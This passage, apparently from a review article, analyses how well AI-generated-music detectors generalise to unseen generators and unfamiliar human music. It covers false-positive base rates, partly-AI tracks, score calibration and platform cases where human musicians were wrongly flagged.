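For MUSEBENCH, Liu and colleagues trained their nine research detectors ten times, leaving out a different generator each time, and then tested each detector on the missing one. These are the percentages of AI tracks that five of the detectors missed:

| Generator left out | Peak detector | SpecTTTra | ConvNeXt | AST | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 3.4 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
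| MAGNeT | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JASCO | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AudioLDM2 | 15.9 | 46.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mustango | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Riffusion | 96.6 | 51.8 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stable Audio Open | 92.7 | 19.7 | 39.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Lyria RealTime | 97.3 | 30.5 | 40.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Suno | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Udio | 61.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

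Leaving a generator out of the training data tends either to make the peak detector miss nearly all of that generator's tracks or to have little effect. Without Lyria RealTime in training, the detector missed 97.3% of its tracks, up from 15.6%. For Riffusion, the rate rose from 3.6% to 96.6%. Leaving out MAGNeT made no difference, because MusicGen uses the same codec and stayed in the training data.

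Similarities between the generators probably inflate the scores throughout the table. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO trained them on music licensed from Shutterstock and Pond5 and on Meta's internal collections. Mustango and AudioLDM2 both learned from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, or from material derived from it. If generators that learned from the same music sound alike, a detector trained on one should detect the others more easily. For the peak detector, shared decoder designs are a better explanation, since training data do not affect where the peaks can appear.

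The Suno and Udio tracks also share a file format, because both come from SONICS. A network could learn the frequency at which the spectrum ends in Udio's files and use it to recognise Suno's files. A new company's generator, with its own training music, decoder and file format, would be a harder test than any in the table.

ResNet18 missed at most 0.9% of tracks from any generator, but it also wrongly flagged 71.6% of the 8,672 human recordings in a test by Liu and colleagues. Artists had uploaded these recordings to FMA before 2010. SpecTTTra flagged 60.3% of them, AST 20.2% and the peak detector 5.6%. For this test the detectors had trained on all ten generators and on human music from other sources. ResNet18 evidently tends to label unfamiliar music as AI-generated, which helps it detect unseen generators but also causes false alarms on music by unseen musicians. The peak detector tends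 to label music as human, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias partly explains its good score on the old recordings.

A test needs to include both a generator and a collection of human music that the detector did not see in training. Without the unseen human music, a detector that flags everything unusual as AI-generated would appear to generalise to new generators.

### Modelling human music alone

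For MusicDET, the normalising flow that learns from human music alone, no generator is in principle more "unseen" than another.

Han and colleagues calculate the energy at each time and frequency in four seconds of music at 16 kHz. Convolutional layers turn this into features, which the method splits into a low and a high frequency band. Rhythm and fundamental pitches dominate the low band, while the high band contains overtones and sharp attacks. Each band goes through its own small flow, and a final flow combines them and learns how they relate, for instance how overtones line up with their fundamentals.

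The central operation in each flow leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the other half. Suppose the unchanged value is 2, and a network computes from it a scale of 2 and a shift of 1. The other value, 3, then becomes $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$. Anyone with the 2 and the 7 can recompute the scale and shift and recover the 3. This reversibility makes it possible to calculate the likelihood exactly.

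Han and colleagues compared MusicDET with detectors that had trained on human music and one generator at a time. They tested every detector on all the generators in a dataset and averaged the equal error rates, in percent:

| Detector | FakeMusicCaps (5 generators) | SONICS (5 versions of Suno and Udio) |
|---|---|---|
| MusicDET, human music only | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Wav2Vec2, fully retrained | 11.46 | 12.74 |
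| SpecTTTra-α | 17.63 | 2.66 |
| ViT | 22.65 | 1.23 |
| MusicDET with AI examples as well | 0.89 | 0.00 |

On FakeMusicCaps, a set of ten-second clips from open generators, MusicDET has a clearly better average than detectors trained on one generator. The competitors' averages include the generator each was trained on, so they did worse on unseen generators than the averages suggest. SpecTTTra-α, for example, had an equal error rate of 38.9% on Mustango after training on MusicGen. But on SONICS, ViT and SpecTTTra-α both beat MusicDET, although the paper's abstract describes MusicDET as consistently better than conventional detectors.

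The 0.00% in the last row is suspiciously good. A detector trained on a single version of Suno or Udio separated the songs of every other version from human music without error, although the peak detector failed to generalize even from one Udio version to the next. Some difference unrelated to the decoder probably helped, possibly the different compression histories of the human and AI songs in SONICS. Those could also help the version of the detector trained only on human music.

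On FakeMusicCaps, converting tracks to 64 kbps MP3 raised MusicDET's equal error rate from 4.5% to 41.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pitch shifting raised it to 44.7% and white noise to 44.1%, while time stretching lowered it slightly. The detector evidently depends on fine spectral detail, and common edits alter that detail more than a new generator does.

Han and colleagues checked whether MusicDET just flags unfamiliar styles. When they left jazz out of the training music, the equal error rate on jazz was 2.5%, and when they left out piano music, it was 4.1% on piano. But the human tracks in these tests came from the same collection as the training tracks. A harder test would use human music from another source, such as the old FMA recordings on which most of the MUSEBENCH detectors failed.

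### Vocals, effects and structure

Sofia takes another route, basing its decision on musical qualities that should outlast any one decoder. Its developers are also Han and colleagues, but a different group from the one behind MusicDET. They chose five pretrained networks to describe each song:

- RawNet2, applied to the separated voice, and Wav2Vec2, for the singing
- Fx-Encoder++, for reverberation, stereo placement and other mixing effects
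- MuQ and MERT, two networks trained on music, for rhythm, harmony and song structure

Each network produces a list of numbers, and a small "expert" layer processes each list. A further network looks at all five lists and decides how much weight each expert gets for that particular song. If $f_k$ is the list from network $k$, $\psi_k$ its expert and $\alpha_k$ its weight, the combined description is

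$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \alpha_k\, \psi_k(f_k) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} f_k$$

The weights add up to 1, and the second term keeps some of every description even when one expert dominates. A simple classifier then labels the song. Han and colleagues trained Sofia on human songs, Suno v3.5 and Udio tracks from SONICS. They kept the five large networks fixed and trained only the rest.

They then built a harder test, MUSIC8K, from eight recent generator versions. They selected 1,000 pop songs, one per artist, used software to describe each song's mood, tempo, key and other properties, and gave the descriptions to the generators. This produced 5,543 AI songs. The F1 scores show how much each part of Sofia contributes:

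| Detector | F1 on MUSIC8K, in percent |
|---|---|
| Audio effects alone | 28.2 |
| SpecTTTra-α | 64.6 |
| Wav2Vec2 alone | 77.6 |
| CLAM | 78.7 |
| RawNet2 on the voice alone | 82.5 |
| All five descriptions, simply joined | 88.1 |
| MERT alone | 89.2 |
| MuQ alone | 95.3 |
| Sofia, with weights chosen for each song | 97.2 |

MuQ alone comes within two points of the full system and beats all five descriptions joined together. Most of the improvement therefore comes from one good pretrained music network, and the rest from how Sofia combines it with the others.

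Sofia's 18.5-point F1 lead over CLAM, the strongest earlier detector in the test, is also hard to interpret. When the results for each generator are weighted by its number of songs, CLAM caught 86% of the AI songs and Sofia 95%. With no false alarms, those rates would give F1 scores of 92.7 and 97.2. Sofia's published score is 97.2, but CLAM's is 78.7, so CLAM must also have flagged many human songs if the figures are consistent. The paper's list of test songs contains no human ones, so most of the lead depends on the detectors' results on human music whose amount and origin are unknown.

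The detection rates are still good evidence that Sofia transfers to new versions. It detected 97.3% of songs from Suno v5.5, 83.2% from Suno v5 and 85.5% from Mureka v9, a commercial generator absent from its training data. CLAM detected 94.6%, 69.6% and 69.9%, respectively. Sofia was trained on Suno v3.5, so the Suno results measure transfer to later versions of a generator, not to a generator from an unknown company.

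Han and colleagues adapted Sofia to generators that remain difficult, using a few examples from each. With 50 songs from Suno v5, F1 on that generator rose from 80.2 to 98.6. Five songs were enough to reach an F1 of at least 96 on each of the six generators they tried. But they made a separate adapted copy for each generator and did not report how the copies performed on other generators. A platform would need to run all the copies or find a way to merge them.

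Han and colleagues warn that vocals, effects and structure may become less informative as generators improve, and that any fixed set of features may gradually become outdated. They see lasting value in the framework, which can incorporate newer music networks. The evidence supports this modest claim better than the claim that the method is independent of the generator. The design does not prevent a pretrained network from picking up decoder traces along with harmony and rhythm.

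### One small classifier per generator

IncrementDET still needs examples from each new generator, but it is designed to keep each update small. Du and colleagues pass five seconds of music through MuQ, which stays fixed, and summarise the output as 2,048 numbers. For each known generator, they train one logistic regression, called a needle, to separate that generator's tracks from 2,000 human ones. If any needle scores a track above its own threshold, the detector flags the track and names the generator whose needle responded most strongly.

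Adding a generator means training one more needle, a step called enrollment. The existing needles keep their weights. This prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which an ordinary network trained only on new material overwrites what it learned before.

Every new needle is also another chance to flag a human track by mistake. If each of $n$ needles wrongly flags a share $\alpha'$ of human tracks and their errors are independent, the overall false positive rate is $1-(1-\alpha')^n$. Twelve needles at 5% each would give 46%. To keep the overall rate at a target $\alpha$, Du and colleagues tighten every threshold with a standard formula, the Šidák correction:

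$$\alpha' = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

For twelve needles and a target false positive rate of 5%, each needle may flag only 0.43% of human tracks. The researchers set the thresholds on 2,000 held-out human tracks, so about nine tracks determine each threshold. As the number of needles grew, the measured false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 33.6% without the correction, but stayed between 3.2% and 4.3% with it. With a hundred needles, each could flag only 0.05% of human tracks, or one in 2,000, so adding needles also requires more verified human music.

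#### Testing on generators as they arrive

The test covers twelve generators. Du and colleagues took some of the outputs from FakeMusicCaps and made the rest themselves. Their new dataset, EvoMusicFake-17K, adds 6,000 tracks from six recent generators and 11,111 human tracks from four platforms. All the music is instrumental. To remove differences between file formats, they converted everything to 16 kHz mono, matched the loudness and gave the detectors the same five-second window of each track.

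They first left out each generator in turn and trained on the other eleven. Then they gave IncrementDET 25 tracks from the missing one. The table shows the percentage of AI tracks caught, for a selection of generators, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human tracks:

| Generator left out | SpecTTTra, no examples | IncrementDET, no examples | IncrementDET, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 58.0 | 99.0 | at least 97.5 |
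| LeVo | 63.5 | 94.5 | at least 97.5 |
| InspireMusic | 13.0 | 80.5 | at least 97.5 |
| Mureka | 10.5 | 11.5 | at least 97.5 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 5.0 | 9.0 | at least 97.5 |
| DiffRhythm 1 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 68.5 |
| Suno | 34.5 | 25.5 | 57.0 |

IncrementDET missed about nine in ten tracks from Mureka and DiffRhythm 2 without examples from them. With 25 example tracks, it caught nearly all of them. Both generators leave clear traces, but these differ from the traces the detector had learned from other generators.

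A needle for one generator often helps detect a similar generator that doesn't have its own needle yet. Du and colleagues grouped the generators by how they produce audio and found that needles within a group usually point in similar directions. This similarity predicts how well detection transfers between generators. The two DiffRhythm versions were an exception despite their shared name. The first generates a whole song at once, while the second works in successive blocks.

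Suno was the hardest generator to learn from a few tracks, perhaps partly because its 25 examples had to cover two versions, v4.5+ and v5. Another possible reason is that there was AI-generated music among the human tracks. In an early audit, the researchers found a group of accounts on the music platform Jamendo whose uploads were probably AI-generated. Removing 32 of those tracks raised the Suno needle's detection rate from 47.3% to 84.9%, because a few high-scoring "human" tracks had pushed up its threshold. As more AI music enters open platforms, collecting clean human music for calibration will become harder.

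On Pixabay, one of the sources of human music, the researchers removed tracks that a separate detector classified as AI-generated. This screening may also have helped their own detector by removing genuine human tracks that resemble AI music, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. On human music from two platforms that they had not used for training or calibration, the false positive rate was 5.5–7.9%, above the 5% target.

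#### Forgetting and what the needles add

After all twelve generators had been added one at a time, IncrementDET detected 97.2% of AI tracks. SpecTTTra detected 81.4% when fully retrained at every step and 30.0% when trained only on each new generator. The order of the generators made no difference to IncrementDET, because each needle is trained independently.

Much of that advantage comes from MuQ. A single classifier on the same MuQ features, retrained on 3,300 stored tracks from earlier generators, reached 95.7%. The separate needles help more when the limit on false positives is strict. With a target of 1% false positives, they caught 90.8% of AI tracks, compared with 77.7% for the single classifier. They also don't need stored tracks from earlier generators, and their output can show the operator which generator probably made a track.

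The success of MuQ in both Sofia and IncrementDET does not settle whether musical content generalises better than low-level traces. Du and colleagues used an automatic rule to select one of MuQ's 13 layers, and it always selected one of the first two. Early layers usually describe local sound rather than song structure, so the needles probably respond to how the audio was produced. Sofia uses MuQ's last layer. Testing an early layer and the last layer on the same songs would show how much the musical description adds.

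The two sets of results are not directly comparable either. Sofia analysed songs with vocals and had already trained on Suno, whereas IncrementDET was given five seconds of instrumental music and had no Suno tracks to train on when Suno was the missing generator. Du and colleagues left songs with vocals for later work, although Suno and Mureka produce vocals by default. One extension they propose is to separate the voice and give it its own needles.

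### Computing is cheap, examples are not

Retraining takes little computing power. The speed-invariant detector from *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* trains in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card once its fingerprints are ready. On a similar card, updating IncrementDET with 300 tracks took 9 to 14 seconds, while fully retraining SpecTTTra took 14 to 26 minutes per update. All the updates for twelve generators took SpecTTTra less than four hours in total. IncrementDET took under five minutes, about a fiftieth as long, but a streaming service could easily spare four hours on one consumer card.

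Tracks from the new generator are harder to get. The speed-invariant detector used 5,000 AI tracks per generator, about 42 hours of 30-second excerpts. Needles and Sofia's adapted copies need far fewer, but someone still has to notice that a new version exists, generate music with it and check that the examples resemble what users upload. Suno released v4.5+ in July 2025 and v5 that September, so a detector can fall behind within two months. Until it is adapted with new examples, it detects tracks at its rate for unseen generators, which was about one in four for IncrementDET on Suno.

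Researchers often save this effort by reusing older collections, as Liu and colleagues did with the SONICS songs. The five studies that tested detectors on generators outside their training data covered these versions of the best-known commercial services:

| Study | Suno | Udio | Lyria |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MusicDET*, May 2026 | v2, v3, v3.5 | 32 and 130 | none |
| *Beyond Artifacts* (Sofia), June 2026 | v2 to v5.5 | 32 and 130 | none |
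| *Improved Robustness*, July 2026 | v3.5, v5 | one version from SONICS | none |
| *MUSEBENCH*, October 2026 | v2, v3, v3.5 | 32 and 130 | RealTime |
| *IncrementDET*, November 2026 | v4.5+, v5 | none | none |

Only Sofia's developers tested Suno v5.5, the newest Suno version in any of the five. None of the five tested a Udio version newer than those in SONICS, so their high Udio scores are for versions from 2024. Lyria appears only in its real-time form, which Liu and colleagues accessed through Google's API and list without a version number. If Google changes the model behind that API, the one published result for Lyria may stop applying even though the name stays the same.

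## False alarms and tracks that are only partly AI

Keeping up with new generators does not help a platform much if its detector also flags human music. How much harm a false positive rate does depends on how common AI-generated music is among the tracks the detector checks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On 100,000 tracks it produces these results:

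| Share of tracks that are AI | AI tracks flagged | Human tracks flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 43,560 | 560 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 91.7% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50.0% |

The detector is the same in every row, yet in the last one half of its accusations are false. If $\pi$ is the share of AI tracks, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the odds that a flagged track is AI-generated are

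$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{r}{f}$$

The detector supplies only the second factor, which is 99 here. The first comes from the music.

In June 2026, AI-generated tracks made up 44% of deliveries to Deezer but only 1–3% of its streams. A flag on a new upload is therefore much more likely to be correct than the same flag on a song someone is streaming.

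That month Deezer also opened a free tool that checks people's playlists on 20 streaming services. It advertises the tool as 99.8% accurate, but that figure accounts only for missed AI tracks. For human music, Deezer claims fewer than 1 false alarm in 10,000 tracks.

Playlists offer a rough check on that claim. Deezer found AI tracks in the playlists of 43% of people switching to it, so the other 57% had no flagged tracks. Suppose each person brought 500 human recordings and the detector erred independently on each. At a false positive rate of 1%, 99% of them would have at least one human track flagged, and at 1 in 10,000 about 5% would. For 57% to have no flags, the rate could be at most about 0.11%. The library size is a guess, and the limit would be higher if errors clustered in a few genres, but a rate near 1% looks unlikely.

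### Unfamiliar human music

Research detectors do much worse on human music from a new source, such as the pre-2010 FMA recordings in MUSEBENCH. The table compares the false positive rates that Liu and colleagues measured on those recordings with the rates on human music from the same sources as the training data. The last column gives $r/f$, the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a track is AI, where $r$ is the share of AI tracks the detector caught in the main test and $f$ is its false positive rate on the old recordings.

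| Detector | Human tracks flagged, familiar sources | Human tracks flagged, old FMA | Factor $r/f$ on old FMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak detector | 2.0% | 5.6% | 17 |
| AST | 0.0% | 20.2% | 5.0 |
| M5 | 9.9% | 24.2% | 4.1 |
| Bispectral classifier | 27.4% | 44.1% | 1.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 56.5% | 1.8 |
| ViT | 0.3% | 59.3% | 1.7 |
| SpecTTTra | 0.6% | 60.3% | 1.7 |
| RawNet2 | 31.6% | 60.4% | 1.6 |
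| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 71.6% | 1.4 |

ResNet18's jump from 0% to 71.6% may be partly due to file format. The human-made tracks it was trained on came from YouTube and Jamendo, and an FMA file with no sound above about 16 kHz has the same upper frequency limit as a MusicGen track. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A program that labelled every track human would have scored 100% on the old recordings, so the peak detector's 94.4% could reflect either skill or a tendency to flag few tracks. The main test shows that it can detect AI music from known generators. It caught 97.2% of the AI tracks, and a flag from it was more than three times as strong evidence of AI as a flag from AST.

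On unseen generators the advantage can vanish. When Liu and colleagues left Lyria RealTime out of the training data, the peak detector caught 2.7% of its tracks, about half the rate at which it flagged old human recordings. A flag would then be weak evidence that a track was *not* from Lyria. AST caught 92.6%, for a factor of 4.6. (These factors are approximate, because the versions with a generator left out were trained separately from those that judged the FMA tracks.)

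Liu and colleagues report each detector at a single threshold. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that every detector flagged the same share of unfamiliar human music, then count the AI tracks each one missed.

Resemble AI, one of the two commercial services tested, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human-made tracks as AI-generated. It flagged AI-generated tracks 0.91 times as often, so a flag from it slightly lowers the odds that a track is AI-generated. At Ircam Amplify's error rates, 86% of flags would be right if 44% of tracks were AI-generated, but only 7% would be right if 1% were.

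These rates don't show which musicians are most at risk. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that electronic music, including 1980s synthesiser tracks, darkwave and post-punk, attracts the most false alarms, but she gives no error rates by genre. The pattern is plausible, since drum machines and software synthesisers lack the room noise and small irregularities of a live recording. If false alarms are concentrated in these genres, an average rate understates the risk for a darkwave producer, who may have song after song flagged.

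### Edited human music

Most tests of false alarms use recordings as the artist released them, but uploads also include remixes, slowed versions and re-encoded copies. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell such edited versions from AI-generated ones. They searched YouTube for versions of 95 songs and kept 933 videos, a third of them AI-generated, a third edited and a third original. The originals served only as a reference.

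The training set had 65 songs, and the validation and test sets had 15 each. All versions of a song stayed in the same set, so the detector could not succeed by recognising a melody. The team cut the audio into ten-second clips and fine-tuned PaSST, a spectrogram transformer already trained to recognise everyday sounds.

The detector correctly identified 83.6% of the AI clips and 72.0% of the edited ones, misclassifying the other 28% of the edited clips as AI. F1 was 0.836 for AI clips and 0.720 for edited ones. The team counted a whole video as AI if at least a third of its clips had an AI score of 0.6 or more, which gave a balanced accuracy of 81.1%.

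The whole-video scores cannot come from the 45 AI and 52 edited videos listed as the test set, because no number of correct answers out of 97 gives the published accuracy of 81.73%. They exactly fit the 56 AI and 48 edited videos listed as the validation set, with six AI versions missed and 13 edited ones flagged. Either the two sets are swapped in the paper's list, or the scores come from the videos the team used to choose its decision rule, which would inflate them slightly. In both cases, the false positive rate would be 27%, close to the rate for clips.

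Editing caused almost no false alarms in the six-layer network of Afchar and colleagues, which labels audio as human by default. In the YouTube study, both classes contained a lot of processed audio, so the detector had no such default. Whether edited human music causes false alarms therefore depends heavily on what the detector learned to treat as normal.

The labels are also uncertain. Moroşanu and colleagues relied on video descriptions and manual checks, and they note that some "edited" videos may involve AI tools. Some videos labelled as AI may also be partly human, since one of the search terms was "AI cover", which often means a human recording with a synthetic voice on top.

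### Tracks with both human and AI parts

MUSEBENCH has a set of 9,887 "human-AI co-created" tracks, but it does not test mixtures. Liu and colleagues asked 31 professional musicians how they would improve various human pieces, turned the comments into prompts, matched them to similar recordings and had MusicGen-Style, a relative of MusicGen, remix each one. A person wrote the original music, but the generator's decoder produced the whole waveform. These are the percentages of remixes that the detectors took for human:

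| Detector | Remixes missed |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0% |
| ViT | 1.7% |
| AST | 4.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 12.8% |
| RawNet2 | 16.9% |
| M5 | 20.1% |
| Resemble AI | 21.0% |
| SpecTTTra | 33.6% |
| Bispectral classifier | 36.7% |
| Peak detector | 36.8% |
| Ircam Amplify | 39.6% |

ResNet18's perfect score seems less impressive given that it wrongly flagged 71.6% of old human recordings as AI-generated. Liu and colleagues suggest that human material may dilute the traces of generation, but a waveform that comes entirely from a decoder contains no human audio. That also makes the peak detector's result puzzling, since it missed only 0.3% of ordinary MusicGen tracks.

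Songs that are only partly AI create a different problem. A producer might keep a human singer and guitarist and generate only the drums. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on such mixtures in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*. They took 240 professionally mixed songs whose parts, called stems, were available separately. They copied each stem with Encodec at 3 kbps and combined originals and copies in every possible way. A song with four stems gives $2^4 = 16$ versions, and the whole collection gave 21,212.

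They described each version by the share of its energy that came from the copied stems:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} \mathrm{RMS}(s_i)^2}{\sum_{i} \mathrm{RMS}(s_i)^2}$$

RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical amplitude of a stem $s_i$, and its square is proportional to the stem's power. If the vocals, drums, bass and guitar have powers of 4, 3, 2 and 1, replacing the drums gives $\alpha = 0.3$ and replacing the guitar gives $\alpha = 0.1$, although each is one of four stems.

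The team then rebuilt the six-layer network of Afchar and colleagues, trained it on complete human tracks and complete Encodec copies, and ran it on the mixtures. It classified 99.97% of complete tracks correctly. On the mixtures, its median score stayed near 0.05 while less than half of the energy was AI, and rose to about 0.97 only when the share passed 90%. At 40–50% AI energy the median was 0.10, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 the detector would label most of those songs as human.

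The detector's scores also depended on which instrument the AI supplied. For songs with exactly vocals, drums, bass and guitar, the researchers compared the scores when each stem was real with the scores when it was an AI copy, across all combinations of the other three. The two sets of scores separated clearly for drums and guitar but overlapped heavily for vocals and bass.

The likely reason is frequency. When the researchers compared the spectra of real and copied stems up to 5 kHz, the copied drums and guitar differed from the originals from about 2.5 kHz upwards. The bass showed almost no difference and the vocals very little. The researchers had smoothed the curves, so the comparison covers the broad shape of the spectrum rather than narrow upsampling peaks. The weak result for vocals matters most in practice, because rights holders are likely to care about songs that put a cloned or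 generated singer over a human band.

A network with the same structure as the original detector did much better when the team trained it to estimate $\alpha$ directly. On 1,792 mixtures of 24 songs that were not in its training data, its estimates were off by 7.6 percentage points on average. The original detector's scores, read as estimates of $\alpha$, were off by 28.9 points, which was worse than guessing the average share every time.

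The researchers have so far tested the estimator only under easy conditions. They used one codec at one low bitrate, used copies of human performances as the "AI" stems, and left out the equalisation and compression that producers normally apply to a mix. They present the work as a foundation for later tools and say that a realistic test needs human stems paired with stems from actual generators.

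Part-AI production also makes it harder to say what counts as a false alarm. Producers often use neural networks to pull the vocals out of an old recording for a remix. Pons and colleagues found that such networks produced constant tones when they used transposed convolutions, so a remix could contain upsampling peaks without any generated music. A detector that flagged it as AI-generated would be wrong, even though the peaks did come from a neural network.

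### What a score means

Many public tools show a percentage, and King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warns that platforms can treat an estimate such as "93% human" as a verdict. Readers can also take it to mean that 7% of the song is AI. That reading is wrong for an ordinary detector, which gave a median score of 10% to mixtures with 40–50% AI energy. Even the network trained to estimate the AI share gave fully human songs 5–10%.

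A detector's score is a probability only if someone has calibrated it, so that about 90% of tracks with a score of 0.9 are AI-generated. To calibrate it, the operator takes a labelled sample of the tracks the platform receives and groups them by score. The operator then calculates the share of each group that is AI-generated and fits a curve that converts scores into those shares.

Calibration holds only for one mix of AI and human music. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half AI, and gives a track a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In a catalogue where 1% of tracks are AI, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, and the probability that the track is AI is 8%. Among uploads that are 44% AI, it is 88%. A platform would therefore need to convert scores to probabilities separately for new deliveries and old catalogue, and to revise both conversions as the share of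 AI music rises.

A curve that is right on average can still be wrong for darkwave or low-bitrate files, so each large group needs its own check. Checking a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of verified human music. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks, an operator would have to test it on about 30,000 human tracks with no false alarms. Old recordings are easy to verify but do not sound like current production. Recent ones are harder to trust. Du and colleagues found that some of their supposedly human tracks from Jamendo came from probable AI accounts.

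Asking musicians does not settle whether a track used AI. SubmitHub, a service that connects musicians with playlist curators and blogs, ran its detector on more than a million tracks released in July 2026 and flagged nearly 40% as using AI, according to Interspace Music's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use*. Simpson, in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*, reports that 31% of the flagged artists told SubmitHub they had used no AI tools.

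If all of them told the truth and the same share applied to every flagged release, 12% of all releases would be false alarms. Assuming the detector missed nothing, human tracks would make up at least the 60% that passed plus this 12%, and the false positive rate would be about 17%. If all of them lied, the rate would be zero. Simpson suggests that some lied and some told the truth. Musicians have a reason to deny using AI when a distributor may reject the song, so the detector's accuracy cannot be measured from their denials.

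A calibrated probability would let a platform match its response to the harm an error would do. If a wrongful flag is $c$ times as bad as a missed AI track, flagging makes sense only when the probability of AI exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, and 99% when deleting a human song is 99 times as bad as leaving an AI song online. The same score might therefore justify human review but not deletion.

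### What happens to a flagged track

The consequences for a flagged track differ by company. Deezer labels the track, automatically removes it from algorithmic recommendations and leaves it out of editorial playlists. Listeners can still find and play it. The company says going further, for example by deleting AI music or cutting off its royalties, would need careful consideration. Its June 2026 announcement does not mention any way for an artist to contest a label.

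*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, which two Deezer researchers co-wrote, recommends more caution. Its ethics statement calls false positives an "asymmetric threat" because wrongly flagging a musician can do irreparable financial and reputational harm. It recommends using a score as one signal for a human reviewer, not as the sole basis for automatic enforcement. It also asks platforms to explain which forms of AI involvement their detectors flag, since classifying every track as either AI or human can penalise legitimate music made partly with AI. Automatically removing a track from recommendations is milder than deleting it, but it is still enforcement without a reviewer.

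Most musicians' songs go through a detector before they reach a streaming service. Musicians send their songs to a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which passes them on, often without any authentication, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. But in April 2026 Believe, TuneCore's parent company, announced that it would use detectors to block music made with unlicensed generators, and that even partial AI use might make a song ineligible, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). That September, Universal Music Group sued DistroKid, accusing it of distributing infringing recordings and low-quality AI music. DistroKid denies the accusations. Distributors therefore have a growing incentive to block doubtful songs.

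Streaming services follow no common rule on AI music. Tidal told Michigan Public in 2025 that it was working on ways to identify, tag and "when necessary remove" AI content. Bandcamp bans AI-generated music, according to Boisvert. A survey by the digital-forensics specialist Neal Krawetz, as summarised by AI Productivity, found that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, Deezer and Apple Music all label some AI content but do not agree on what counts. One service could therefore class a song with human lyrics and a generated voice as AI while another classes it as human.

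Musicians have publicly disputed several of these decisions:

- **Zao**, an American metalcore band, was preparing a new EP in April 2026 when TuneCore, its distributor for over a decade, questioned whether it had used generative AI. The band published its recording sessions as proof, and at first could not reach a person who could explain the decision, 凤凰网 reports.
- **Papa Michigan**, a veteran Jamaican dancehall artist, also had a song flagged by TuneCore. He posted a video of the studio and the musicians who had played on it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026).
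- **JKLN**, an independent artist, lost a song from Apple Music, iTunes and TikTok after her distributor, Ditto Music, flagged it. She says she wrote, recorded and mixed it herself. Spotify kept the song, as Wieduwilt, in *Real artist’s song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music*, describes.

These accounts come mostly from the musicians, and the reports do not include the detectors' scores, so we cannot tell from them how often such errors happen. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complains that DistroKid's crackdown on AI songs is also deleting real artists, but gives no count.

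All three musicians appealed to the public. They could offer session files and footage of the players to show how they made the music, but this evidence helps only if a reviewer is willing to look at it. A detector with readable weights, such as the peak detector, would also let the reviewer check whether the frequencies behind a flag match a known decoder. A musician cannot make this check with a closed commercial service that returns only a label.

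Musicians and listeners also accuse others of using AI. According to 凤凰网, The Verge reported in August 2026 on electronic producers who search other people's tracks for odd traces, check their profiles and name suspects on social media. The same article describes Lee Neitzel, an American musician with a career of over 30 years, who remade a song he had released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for their opinions. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some people doubted that he had made the song himself.

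Volunteers have turned such suspicions into public databases. One database, SoullessMusic, combines several open detectors, including the SONICS models and one that looks for spectral fingerprints. It also searches the metadata for tags left by generators, and its creator reviews each submission by hand, according to 404 Media. He admits the system is not perfect. The published SONICS detector did worse than guessing on Oh's small set of unfamiliar tracks, so he has to catch a lot of mistakes himself.

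Some AI music is missed despite strict enforcement. Lee (2026) writes in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue went unlabelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. Krawetz argues that partial labelling leads listeners to assume any song without a label is human-made.

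## Must detection lose in the end?

Some researchers and companies expect detectors to keep missing AI tracks however much they improve. The practical argument is that generators and edits change quickly. There is also a mathematical argument, which comes from research on AI-written text.

### The cat-and-mouse argument

Afchar and colleagues base the practical argument on the claim that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method." In their view, retraining can fix only the cases someone has already thought of. They call detection a "cat-and-mouse game" and expect developers to patch detectors regularly, like antivirus software.

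People run antivirus software even though it lags behind the newest viruses, because most of the viruses they encounter are old. A music detector that lags behind the newest generator can likewise still catch music from earlier ones. However, antivirus software can also watch for harmful behaviour, while these detectors have only the sound to analyse.

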